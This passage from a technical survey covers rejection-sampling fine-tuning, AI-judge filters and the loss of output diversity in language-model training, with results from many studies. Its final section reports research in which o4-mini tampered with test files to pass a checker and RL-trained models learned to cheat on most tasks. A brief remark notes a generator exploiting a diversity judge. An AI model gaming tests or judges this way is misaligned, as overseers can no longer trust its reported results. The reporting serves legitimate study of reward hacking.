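Training on all the runs with no filter raised the student's score by 21.5 points. Discarding the failed runs added only 2.4 points to that, and masking their harmful steps instead added 3.7. Even training on the failed runs alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%. The runs came from a stronger agent, so the student could learn from them how to use the tools and search the code, whether or not the final patch passed.

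Masking beat discarding by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so this gap alone is modest evidence. Masking also gained 1.1 points in the comparison on failed runs, which is stronger evidence because it covers five training runs.

The judge that chose the steps agreed with human labels on only 59% of 444 steps. It flagged 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. A weak judge can still help because a wrong flag masks only one step. Also masking the flagged steps in successful runs lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%, probably because harmful steps are rarer in those runs, so by the precision formula a larger share of the flags are wrong.

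### How much the generator has left to learn

Selection can also fail to help because the generator already solves most of the training questions. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. An answer passed the verifier only if it exactly matched the product recorded in a patent database.

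In the first stage, the researchers trained the models on reasoning that a larger model, Kimi K3, had written when given the product. In the second, each model wrote eight answers for each of the 40,000 training reactions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a selection of the correct ones. In the third, they used DPO, a form of preference training, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. A comparison arm skipped the second stage.

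| Stage | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| After the teacher's reasoning | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| After rejection sampling | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| After preference training | 42.8% | 79.6% |
| Preference training without rejection sampling | 37.1% | 78.8% |

The final 8B model scored 5.7 points higher with rejection sampling, and the 27B model scored 0.8 points higher. After the first stage, the smaller model was right on 16.6% of its training samples and the larger one on 85.8%. The larger model solved 65.5% of the training reactions in all eight attempts, and it learned little from those samples. To compensate, the researchers favored reactions that it solved only some of the time, but they still found no measurable gain from rejection sampling. They suggest measuring the failure rate on the training set before deciding whether further self-training is worthwhile.

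The smaller model mostly became more reliable on reactions it could already solve. Over the last two stages, its single-attempt accuracy, measured by repeated sampling, rose by about 13 points, while the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4. It almost never produced a correct product for reactions that form ring structures called heterocycles, so selection had almost no correct samples to keep. The 27B model learned to solve 42.7% of these reactions from the same teacher's text.

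The size of the later gains depended on the scoring rule, which also accepted answers that appeared inside a reasoning section the model never closed. When Aneesh and colleagues counted only answers that came after the reasoning, rejection sampling still raised the 8B model's score from 26.2% to 34.5%, but preference training added only 0.4 points. The scoring rule also doesn't measure whether a model keeps a correct answer when challenged. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the 8B model lost 11% of its accuracy when tested after rejection sampling and 22% when tested after preference training. The researchers trained each configuration once.

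### Learning from failures as well

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning ignores the rejected samples, whereas most reinforcement learning methods also make bad samples less likely. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how using the rejected samples affects accuracy. They trained two models on mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per round and a verifier that checked whether each answer matched the known one. Their rejection-sampling method, RAFT, drew four answers per prompt, trained the latest model on the correct ones, and repeated. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

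| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes, on some prompts | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ achieved 99%. RAFT++ corrects for taking several training steps on one batch of samples. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops raising the token's probability once that ratio passes a limit. Using the ratio without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

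Training on wrong answers helped only under some conditions. Reinforce gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −1. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, it lowers the probability of all four and has no correct answer to learn from. GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the prompt has no influence. When Xiong and colleagues changed one feature at a time, dropping the all-wrong prompts explained most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, and dividing by the standard deviation had little effect. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops prompts whose answers are all wrong or all right, and it matched GRPO.

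RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 rounds and then fell behind. The researchers attribute this to a rapid loss of variety in RAFT++'s samples.

Many pipelines use rejection sampling as a first step before reinforcement learning, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to analyze weather data, first on questions with checkable answers. At this stage, the best 4-billion-parameter model used reinforcement learning alone, while the best 27-billion-parameter model used rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. This is the reverse of the chemistry result, in which the smaller model needed the extra stage. Chance could account for the difference, because the researchers trained each configuration only once and used the same 125 validation questions to choose the best versions and to compare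 them.

### What a second selector adds

When several candidates pass the first check, a second check can choose among them. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this improves the training data. The task was to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement, and to quote the passages behind the verdict. The researchers had the correct verdicts for training but withheld the human-marked evidence passages until the evaluation.

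The first selector kept candidates whose verdict matched the record. The second scored how closely each quotation matched the text of the contract, which catches invented quotations but not real ones that are irrelevant. The table compares the selected training examples with the human-marked passages using the F1 score, which is 1 when a candidate cites all the marked passages and nothing else.

| Choice among candidates with the right verdict | F1 |
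|---|---|
| First candidate in the list | 0.675 |
| Best quotation score, ties go to the first in the list | 0.707 |
| Best quotation score, ties go to the student model's own answers | 0.694 |
| Best possible choice, using the human marks | 0.726 |

The researchers used the third rule, which achieved 37% of the possible improvement over taking the first candidate. The second rule would have achieved 63%. The tie-break made this much difference because candidates tied on 70.6% of the training rows, usually because all their quotations were exact. The quotation score determined the choice on only 21.8% of rows. Favoring the student's own answers over those of a larger model raised the share of student answers in the training set from about 22% to 82%. A model may learn more easily from text close to what it already writes, but the researchers did not train a model under each rule to test whether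 this benefit outweighs the smaller improvement.

They did compare the whole procedure with something much simpler, training on the bare verdicts without reasoning or quotations.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | F1 of quoted passages | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.493 | – |
| Selected reasoning and quotations | 79.7% | 0.556 | 9.7 GPU-hours |
| Verdicts only | 89.6% | 0.564 | 2.6 GPU-hours |

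Training on verdicts alone did better on verdicts and about as well on quotations, even though its training data contained no quotations. When a model wrongly decides that a contract does not mention something, it quotes nothing, so better verdicts lead to more quoted evidence. Without the verdict-only arm, the rise from 74.7% to 79.7% would have looked like a benefit of selection. In STaR's tests, by contrast, training on reasoning beat training on answers alone. This may be because arithmetic needs intermediate steps, while this task uses the same 17 statements for every contract, and looking up a verdict by statement, without reading the contract, is right 65.9% of the time. Nayakanti and colleagues ran each method once on one dataset and do not claim that either is better in general.

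### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 has the best-known pipeline built around selected samples. Its developers first gathered thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several answers to each at a temperature of 1.0 from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they kept answers with a correct result and a readable format. They used a program to compare mathematical expressions and simple rules to remove repetition and mixed languages.

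Another model, DeepSeek-V3, revised the reasoning and summaries that passed, for format and readability, before they were used for training. The developers also wanted the reasoning in the first person, because users find it more engaging. People rewrote some examples in that style, a model imitated those examples, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may create unwarranted trust, and attributes the vividness of the reasoning mainly to these engineering choices.

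After a round of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled again on a much larger scale. They collected about 600,000 reasoning samples by rejection sampling and added other material, such as writing and factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts the total at about 800,000. The developers fine-tuned on this set before a second round of reinforcement learning, which covered general requests as well as reasoning.

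The developers put much of their work into the verifiers. For 7,655 programming problems without public tests, a model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The developers removed tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose those that exposed known wrong solutions. This guards against rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones, but only for the kinds of mistakes found in the known solutions. When DeepSeek-V3 acted as a judge, its prompt included the reference answer. The developers left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because proofs are hard to check, so the available verifiers also affected which problems the model trained on.

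The final model's scores reflect both rounds of reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning between them, so they can't show how much the 600,000 selected samples contributed or whether a looser filter would have worked as well.

### What filter counts leave open

Some developers now publish how many samples each filter removes. *CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Amazon that answers questions about advertising data by writing and running code. Stronger models generated about 100,000 runs, which then went through three filters.

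| Gate | Runs removed | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Code fails or times out | 42,100 | 57,900 |
| Output is empty or incomplete | 20,500 | 37,400 |
| AI judges find that request, plan and code do not match | 22,300 | 15,100 |

The first two gates are mechanical checks. The AI judges then rejected 60% of the runs that had executed and returned data, so the makeup of the final set depends heavily on the judges' accuracy. We can't determine that accuracy from the counts alone. If the judges accept 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones, a pass rate of about 40% implies that 85% of the accepted runs are good. If they instead accept 30% of bad runs, only 39% of the accepted runs are good.

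Kolekar and colleagues compared stages of training, so their results do not show what the filter contributed. Fine-tuning on the 15,100 runs raised a combined quality score by 2.6 points over an existing system that received full documentation in every prompt, though it made repeated answers slightly less consistent. Adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 9.6 points.

Without a comparison arm, Slinko and colleagues' coding-agent results would have been misleading. Readers would have seen the student rise from 7.0% before training to 30.9% after training on successful runs, but nine tenths of that rise came from training on runs at all, rather than from selecting the successful ones.

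### Tie-breaks and brevity

Many filters also favor short answers. In the weather project, a run had to earn full credit, use the required tool and pass format checks. Yu and colleagues then kept at most two runs per question, choosing those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then fewer tokens. The limit stops easy questions from filling the training set, but it also means the filter keeps only the cleanest and shortest passing runs instead of every run that passes. If eight runs pass, tie on errors and turns, and have normally distributed lengths, the two kept are on average 1.1 standard deviations shorter than the mean of all eight, and the effect would compound if the loop were repeated.

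Choosing the shorter run may be harmless when that run is just more efficient. It is a problem when the longer run is longer because it checks the data twice, since the verifier gives the same credit with or without the check. The researchers did not compare their rule with a random choice among passing runs.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, found a drawback to such a preference in a voice agent that reasons while the user is still talking. They sampled several runs per task and, without an AI judge, kept those that were correct, followed the protocol and stayed within a speech limit. They then repeated the process with the improved model. The agent completed a larger share of tasks but got worse at questions that require several searches in a row, where a good answer takes longer. Every run in the training data was correct, so the decline came from the rule for choosing among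 correct runs.

Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss, using a reward adapted to each type of task that favored thoroughness on those questions and brevity elsewhere. Before reinforcement learning, the agent looked up information before the user finished speaking in every case where it could. After training with an early version of the reward that left out timing, it did so in 21% of those cases, with no loss of correctness. Including timing in the reward raised the share to 61%.

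### Agreement in place of accuracy

When no program can check a run, some builders validate their AI judge by comparing its verdicts with another AI judge's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for an agent that delegates parts of a task to other agents and must decide which files and tools each may use. The model GLM-5.2 produced 4,413 runs and judged them itself, accepting 2,871. To validate the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 of the runs by the same criteria, and the two models agreed on 91%.

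High agreement sets only an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one judge is right on each of the nine runs where they differ. If both are right on all the others, their average accuracy is 95.5%. If both misjudge many of the same runs, it could be far lower, and the agreement would still be 91%. Kohli's panel of nine judges was unanimously wrong often enough to make this a practical concern. The 91% agreement does mean that replacing one judge with the other would change few decisions, and *From Procedures to Permissions* interprets it the same way.

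Two of the other projects compared their AI judges with people and found much lower agreement. The judge of coding steps matched human labels 59% of the time. In the weather project, three meteorologists labeled 100 claims from forecasts as supported, refuted or neither, and the AI judge used in training matched their majority verdict on 63%. The meteorologists agreed with each other on 46% to 57% of the claims, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Both tests used three labels instead of two, which lowers agreement, but neither figure could have been predicted from how often two models agree.

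A filter can still be useful when its accuracy is unknown. The delegation project can demonstrate this because it also trained a comparison model on runs chosen at random instead of by the judge.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Randomly chosen runs | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Runs accepted by the judge | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |

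Here the filter accounts for 7.4 of the 11.6 points gained in task completion, a much larger share than in the coding-agent experiment. When trained without the filter, the model granted permissions less precisely than before training. The judge's verdicts were therefore informative about the runs, although the result doesn't show how many bad runs the judge accepted. People could estimate that by reading 100 of the accepted runs. If 90 were good, the estimated precision for the whole set would be 90%, plus or minus about six points.

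## Measurements of diversity after training on selected samples

Training a model only on correct answers can teach it to solve every problem the same way. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss of variety, because it counts how often answers are right, regardless of how many kinds of right answer the model can give. Best-of-N and expert iteration both need candidates that differ, so variety lost in one round limits the candidates available for selection in the next.

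### Answers, methods, wording and opinions

Samples for one prompt can differ in their final answer, their method or their wording. In the example about twelve pens, candidates 1 and 7 give different answers, candidates 1 and 2 use different methods, and candidates 1 and 4 differ only in wording. When a prompt has no correct answer, as with a political question, samples can also differ in the opinion they express.

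Diversity is easiest to measure in final answers. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples for each GSM8K problem and calculated the share of distinct final answers. To measure diversity of method, they calculated the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. For programs, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, counted the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, which doesn't change when a variable is renamed.

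*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four measures that apply to most kinds of text. The first counts distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected by chance. The second converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs. The third, the Vendi score, uses the same embeddings to calculate an effective number of different answers, which for 16 samples ranges from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). The fourth uses a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradict each other, which comes closest to measuring opinions, although none of the four measures can show which opinions have disappeared.

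Embedding distance is a poor measure of whether two solutions use the same approach. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people label 80 pairs of correct mathematics solutions as using the same or different approaches. Light rewording was enough to make same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs, whether measured by embedding distance or word overlap. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, while two annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

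### How accuracy can hide a loss

Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time, and another always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The table gives the share of problems that each model solves at least once.

| Model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem 30% of the time | 30% | 51% | 66% | 99.7% |
| Always solves 60, never solves 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

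Training that turned the first model into the second would double pass@1. But with 16 samples per problem and a reliable verifier, the first model solves nearly all the problems, while the second still fails on 40.

Dang and colleagues relate pass@k to the average error rate per problem and to how much that rate varies between problems:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average error)² + variance)^(k/2)

The formula is exact for two samples. For the second model, the average error is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24, which gives the 60% in the table. For larger k the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be very loose. At 16 samples, the limit for the second model is 99.9%. A rise in variance therefore doesn't prove that pass@16 has fallen. In their experiments, however, longer supervised training pushed the error rates on individual problems toward 0 and 1, as in the second model.

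Pass@k can hide a loss too. A model that solves every problem by one method has a perfect score at every k.

### How a loop loses a method

A threshold rule preserves the proportions among accepted answers only on average. Suppose one method appears in 10% of a generator's correct answers to a question, and the developer keeps 16 of those answers. The chance that none of the 16 uses the method is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. If none does, and the fine-tuned model produces only the kept answers, it will never use the method on that question, and later rounds can't recover it.

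A method that survives the first round can still disappear later, because each round starts from the proportions that the last one happened to keep. If each round keeps 16 answers, the chance that two random answers use different methods falls by a sixteenth per round on average, to about half its original value after ten rounds. Real loops should lose methods more slowly, since a model also learns a method from other questions. Restarting training from the original model each round, as STaR did, should also slow the loss.

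Keeping only the highest-scoring sample can remove a method much faster. Suppose the judge's scores for the rarer method have the same spread as its scores for the other method but average one standard deviation lower. If the model is trained on the best of every 16 samples, the rarer method's share falls from 10% to about 1.4% after one round and 0.2% after two, even though every answer that uses it is correct.

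Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of correct solutions a model produces. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that training is more likely to raise the probability of a correct solution if that probability was higher at the start. When the probability rises, the gain is proportional to its starting value. Proportional gains alone would leave the ratios between correct solutions unchanged, so the narrowing must come from rare solutions being more likely to get no gain at all.

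Dang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a model that chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. With small enough steps and no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, both GRPO and the basic policy gradient end up choosing a single good option every time. An option that happens to be sampled more early in training is reinforced more, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. Adding a KL penalty to the basic policy gradient prevents this, but the good options then keep their starting proportions, so training never adds variety. A rejection-sampling loop that takes small steps follows the same policy gradient, so the result should apply to it too.

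Repeated training changes diversity even without a judge. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own unfiltered output for nine rounds. At a training temperature of 1, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words in a 13,000-word sample than the first model in the series. But the text was more diverse by a second measure, the chance that two words drawn at random are the same, which fell by nearly half because the most common words made up less of the text. At a training temperature of 0.7, which is within the usual range for rejection sampling, diversity fell by both measures, and at 1.25 it rose by both. To show that a judge reduced diversity, a developer therefore needs to compare the results with those of a loop that keeps samples at random.

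### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through the published training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. The Think version was first trained on about 2.3 million reasoning samples written by two other models, then underwent preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The Instruct version went through the same three stages with data from more sources. The RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning only. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the reasoning before comparing the answers. The table gives changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

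| Version | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised training, and reinforcement learning changed little on average. There were exceptions on individual tasks. On GSM8K, for example, reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The −38 for Instruct reflects more than the loss from its own supervised training, because that version started from the Think model after its supervised stage and regained some of the diversity Think had lost.

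RL-Zero's outputs were varied but less accurate than Think's. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of a weaker model's variety comes from its mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. Of the lost diversity, 83% remained on instruction-following tasks, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all of it had been in wrong programs.

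Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning often moved in opposite directions. In story writing, Think's word-sequence diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its embedding diversity, yet its answers still contradicted each other. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

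The supervised data came from other models, so these figures show the effect of training on a narrow range of text, whether or not a judge selected it. Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models fine-tuned on solutions to reworded mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving over ten epochs, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, answers, operations and embeddings all became less diverse.

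Reinforcement learning also reduces diversity among correct answers, even where the overall loss of diversity is small. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared correct solutions from a Qwen2.5 model before and after GRPO. The diversity of equations, wording and embeddings fell on all six mathematics test sets. R1-Zero-Div, another training method in the comparison, raised equation diversity on GSM8K from 0.59 to 0.99 but lowered wording diversity from 0.45 to 0.40.

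### The loss as overtraining

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the loss of diversity comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning for 20 epochs on a mathematics training set, with eight samples per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

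Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem the model solves with probability p. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With one success in eight samples, the estimate of p is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 almost exactly at 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. For most problems with at least one success, pass@256 has little room to rise, but the estimate from eight samples is rough. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight samples, and its pass@256 is only 92%.

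Two further tests support this account. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. Pass@256 can therefore fall while the model learns to solve new problems. In the second test, training only on problems with no success in eight samples raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder test sets. All of this evidence comes from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

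Rejection-sampling fine-tuning cannot replicate the second test because, unlike reinforcement learning, it gets no training signal from a problem whose samples all fail. It trains only on problems with at least one success, where, by this account, pass@256 can improve least. Keeping every passing sample makes this imbalance worse because it gives easy prompts more weight.

### A study that found no consistent collapse

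Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the same decline and reported no consistent sign of it. They compared the pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 of four trained models with those of their starting models on three sets of competition problems. Pass@10 rose in ten of the twelve comparisons.

The two declines don't fit the study's summary that pass@k fell only when pass@1 also fell, because pass@1 rose in both cases. On AMC'23, for example, the model DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points in pass@1 and lost 1.7 in pass@10. But each test set has only 30 or 40 problems, so one problem accounts for 2.5 to 3.3 points and neither decline is strong evidence.

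Three of the four models were trained with reinforcement learning. Over their nine comparisons, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points on average and pass@10 by 0.2. The gain would shrink in this way if pass@k eventually fell below the starting model's, and k = 10 may be too small to show the fall. Chen and colleagues found that on MATH-500 the model trained with GRPO was ahead of the original model at k = 4, behind by 1.6 points at k = 8, and behind by 3.2 at k = 256. On a harder set, AIME 2025, it was still 1.7 points ahead at k = 8 and fell behind only from k = 16. The k at which the curves cross depends on how hard the problems are, and Hochlehnert and colleagues used hard ones.

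The starting models matter as well. The three reinforcement-learning models all began from a small model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. In Olmo 3, that kind of supervised training caused most of the loss, which a comparison starting after that training would miss. The fourth model, S1.1-7B, learned from a stronger model's reasoning and gained at every k, by up to 13.5 points. Text from a stronger model can introduce methods the student lacked, which selecting among the student's own samples cannot do. Dang and colleagues saw a milder effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its pass@32 didn't fall, but pass@32 began improving more slowly early in training, while pass@1 kept rising steadily.

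Even a rise in pass@k doesn't show whether a model still uses the methods it used before training. Lee and colleagues measured pass@k and the number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem, before and after GRPO.

| Model | pass@32 before | pass@32 after | Approaches before | Approaches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 64.4% | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 71.7% | 1.96 | 1.76 |

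Both models solved more problems but used fewer approaches. The approach counts depend on a language model's judgments, but the conclusions held when the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The evidence that the range of methods narrows is therefore stronger than the evidence that pass@k generally falls, since any fall depends on the model, the problems and the value of k.

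### Stopping early and averaging weights

If overtraining reduces diversity, stopping sooner should help preserve it. Chen and colleagues tested this with a reinforcement learning method that already puts extra weight on failures. On MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, pass@256 fell from 80.9% for the original model to 79.4% after five passes over the training data and 77.9% after 20. Pass@1 rose from 24.4% to 36.0% after five passes and 38.9% after 20. The researchers' own method, which skips problems where more training should add almost nothing to pass@k, reached a pass@1 of 37.1% and a pass@256 of 81.1%.

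Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of two copies of the model, one saved after the first pass through the data and one at the end of training. The averaged model's pass@k was nearly as high as the early copy's, and its pass@1 was at least as high as the late copy's. When a reward model or majority vote chose the answer from several samples per problem, the averaged model beat the late copy by 5% to 7% on MATH-500. Raising the sampling temperature also made answers more varied, but each answer was less likely to be correct. Averaging needs no new data or judge, though the researchers leave open whether it has drawbacks in larger models.

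Rewarding diversity directly has worked less well. When Lee and colleagues used a language model's judgments of diversity as a training reward, the generator learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using more varied approaches.

### Sampling different approaches before filtering

A filter can keep only the methods that the generator produces, so another remedy is to change how the candidates are drawn. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a model propose several approaches to a problem and then write one solution for each. Before training, they removed the instruction to use a given approach, so the model learned to respond to the problem alone. In one version, the model listed approaches with estimated probabilities. In the other, called GROOT, it produced a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and data structure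 to use, and the solutions followed different paths through the tree.

The training problems were 1,833 programming tasks that the generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per task, ordinary sampling solved 42 of these tasks and GROOT solved 155. The table gives results after fine-tuning, averaged over equally hard problems from two other benchmarks.

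| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions, 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions, 64 ordinary samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct solutions, 4 paths through a tree | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct solutions, 4 listed approaches | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Wrong solutions only, 4 listed approaches | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

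Ordinary rejection sampling barely helped on these problems, even with 16 times as many samples. Listing approaches first raised pass@64 more than threefold without lowering pass@1. In a separate comparison that allowed longer answers, it reached a pass@64 of 22.8%, against 13.4% for training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

The last row is the most surprising, because every solution in that training set had failed the tests. Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety mattered more than correctness. But the wrong solutions must have far outnumbered the correct ones, and the researchers describe equalizing the set sizes only for a separate story-planning task, so some of the effect could come from more data or from learning to write solutions that follow a plan. Correctness still added 2.7 points of pass@64 when the approaches were varied.

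Part of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 rose to 18.0% for the model trained on GROOT's solutions but fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the one trained on listed approaches. The model trained on ordinary samples reached 10.9%.

Fithian and colleagues used a simpler procedure with no filter. They asked the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for five solutions, one at a time, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. They then trained the model on all five as if each had been the only one. The table gives the results for three sets of programming tasks.

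| Test set | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

Training on five independent samples instead changed pass@100 by less than four points in either direction, so the gains came from asking for different solutions. The gains were about as large on problems left out of the training data. The passing programs also differed more in structure, with the average distance between their syntax trees on HumanEval+ rising from 0.07 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked for different solutions, the original model wrote ones that averaged 0.40 apart, so it could already produce this variety but rarely did so in ordinary sampling.

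Adding a correctness filter made relatively little difference. Users who take only one answer get worse results, especially for data science, where pass@1 dropped by 6.4 points. With three or more samples and a reliable verifier, the trained model did better on all three test sets. Fithian and colleagues ran a single round and caution that one round does not establish whether the method stays stable when repeated.

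## Inspections of what passes the filter unnoticed

Gurung and colleagues improved a model by training it on programs that had all failed their tests, so a model can learn things from samples that the selection rule never measured, and some of these are unwanted. Wrong answers get through when tests are loose or errors look plausible, and even a correct answer can bring bad reasoning or a bad habit into the training data. To look for such problems, researchers pick a property that the rule ignores and measure it in the retained samples or in a model trained on them.

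When a judge checks only the final answer, the reasoning is an obvious property to inspect. Brown and colleagues found that the reasoning was mostly sound in accepted solutions to grade-school problems, but it can be much less reliable on hard ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models, about the size of GPT-2, were trained only on valid solutions to synthetic problems, where a program can check every step. Correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning on problems like those in training, but 31.6% of them came with invalid reasoning on the hardest problems, which needed longer reasoning than the training examples.

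### Cheating in about 1% of the samples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a few cheating samples get past a filter. The task is the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the problem and a space for the answer, and one with the test that checks the answer. It can edit both, as coding agents often can. The filter accepts any sample whose test passes. A sample cheats if it passes without solving the original problem, which it can do only by tampering with the files. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem identifies every such case.

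OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, generated about 16,000 solutions, of which 15,599 passed and were kept. In about 190 of these (1.2%), o4-mini had cheated. The prompt did not ask for this, but the model sometimes tampered with the files when it could not find a solution.

The filter's precision is high (98.8%) mainly because o4-mini solved almost all the problems. If it wrote exactly 16,000 solutions, about 590 failed to solve the original problem, and roughly a third of those passed the filter by cheating. By the precision formula, if a generator solved half its problems and passed the filter by cheating on a third of the rest, about a quarter of the resulting training set would be cheating solutions.

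The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 15,599 samples, and afterwards the models almost never cheated. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, using the test result as the main reward. Several models learned to cheat, some within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated 80% to 90% of the time at their peak during training and over 96% of the time in the final evaluation. These two models also solved fewer problems without cheating than they had earlier in training.

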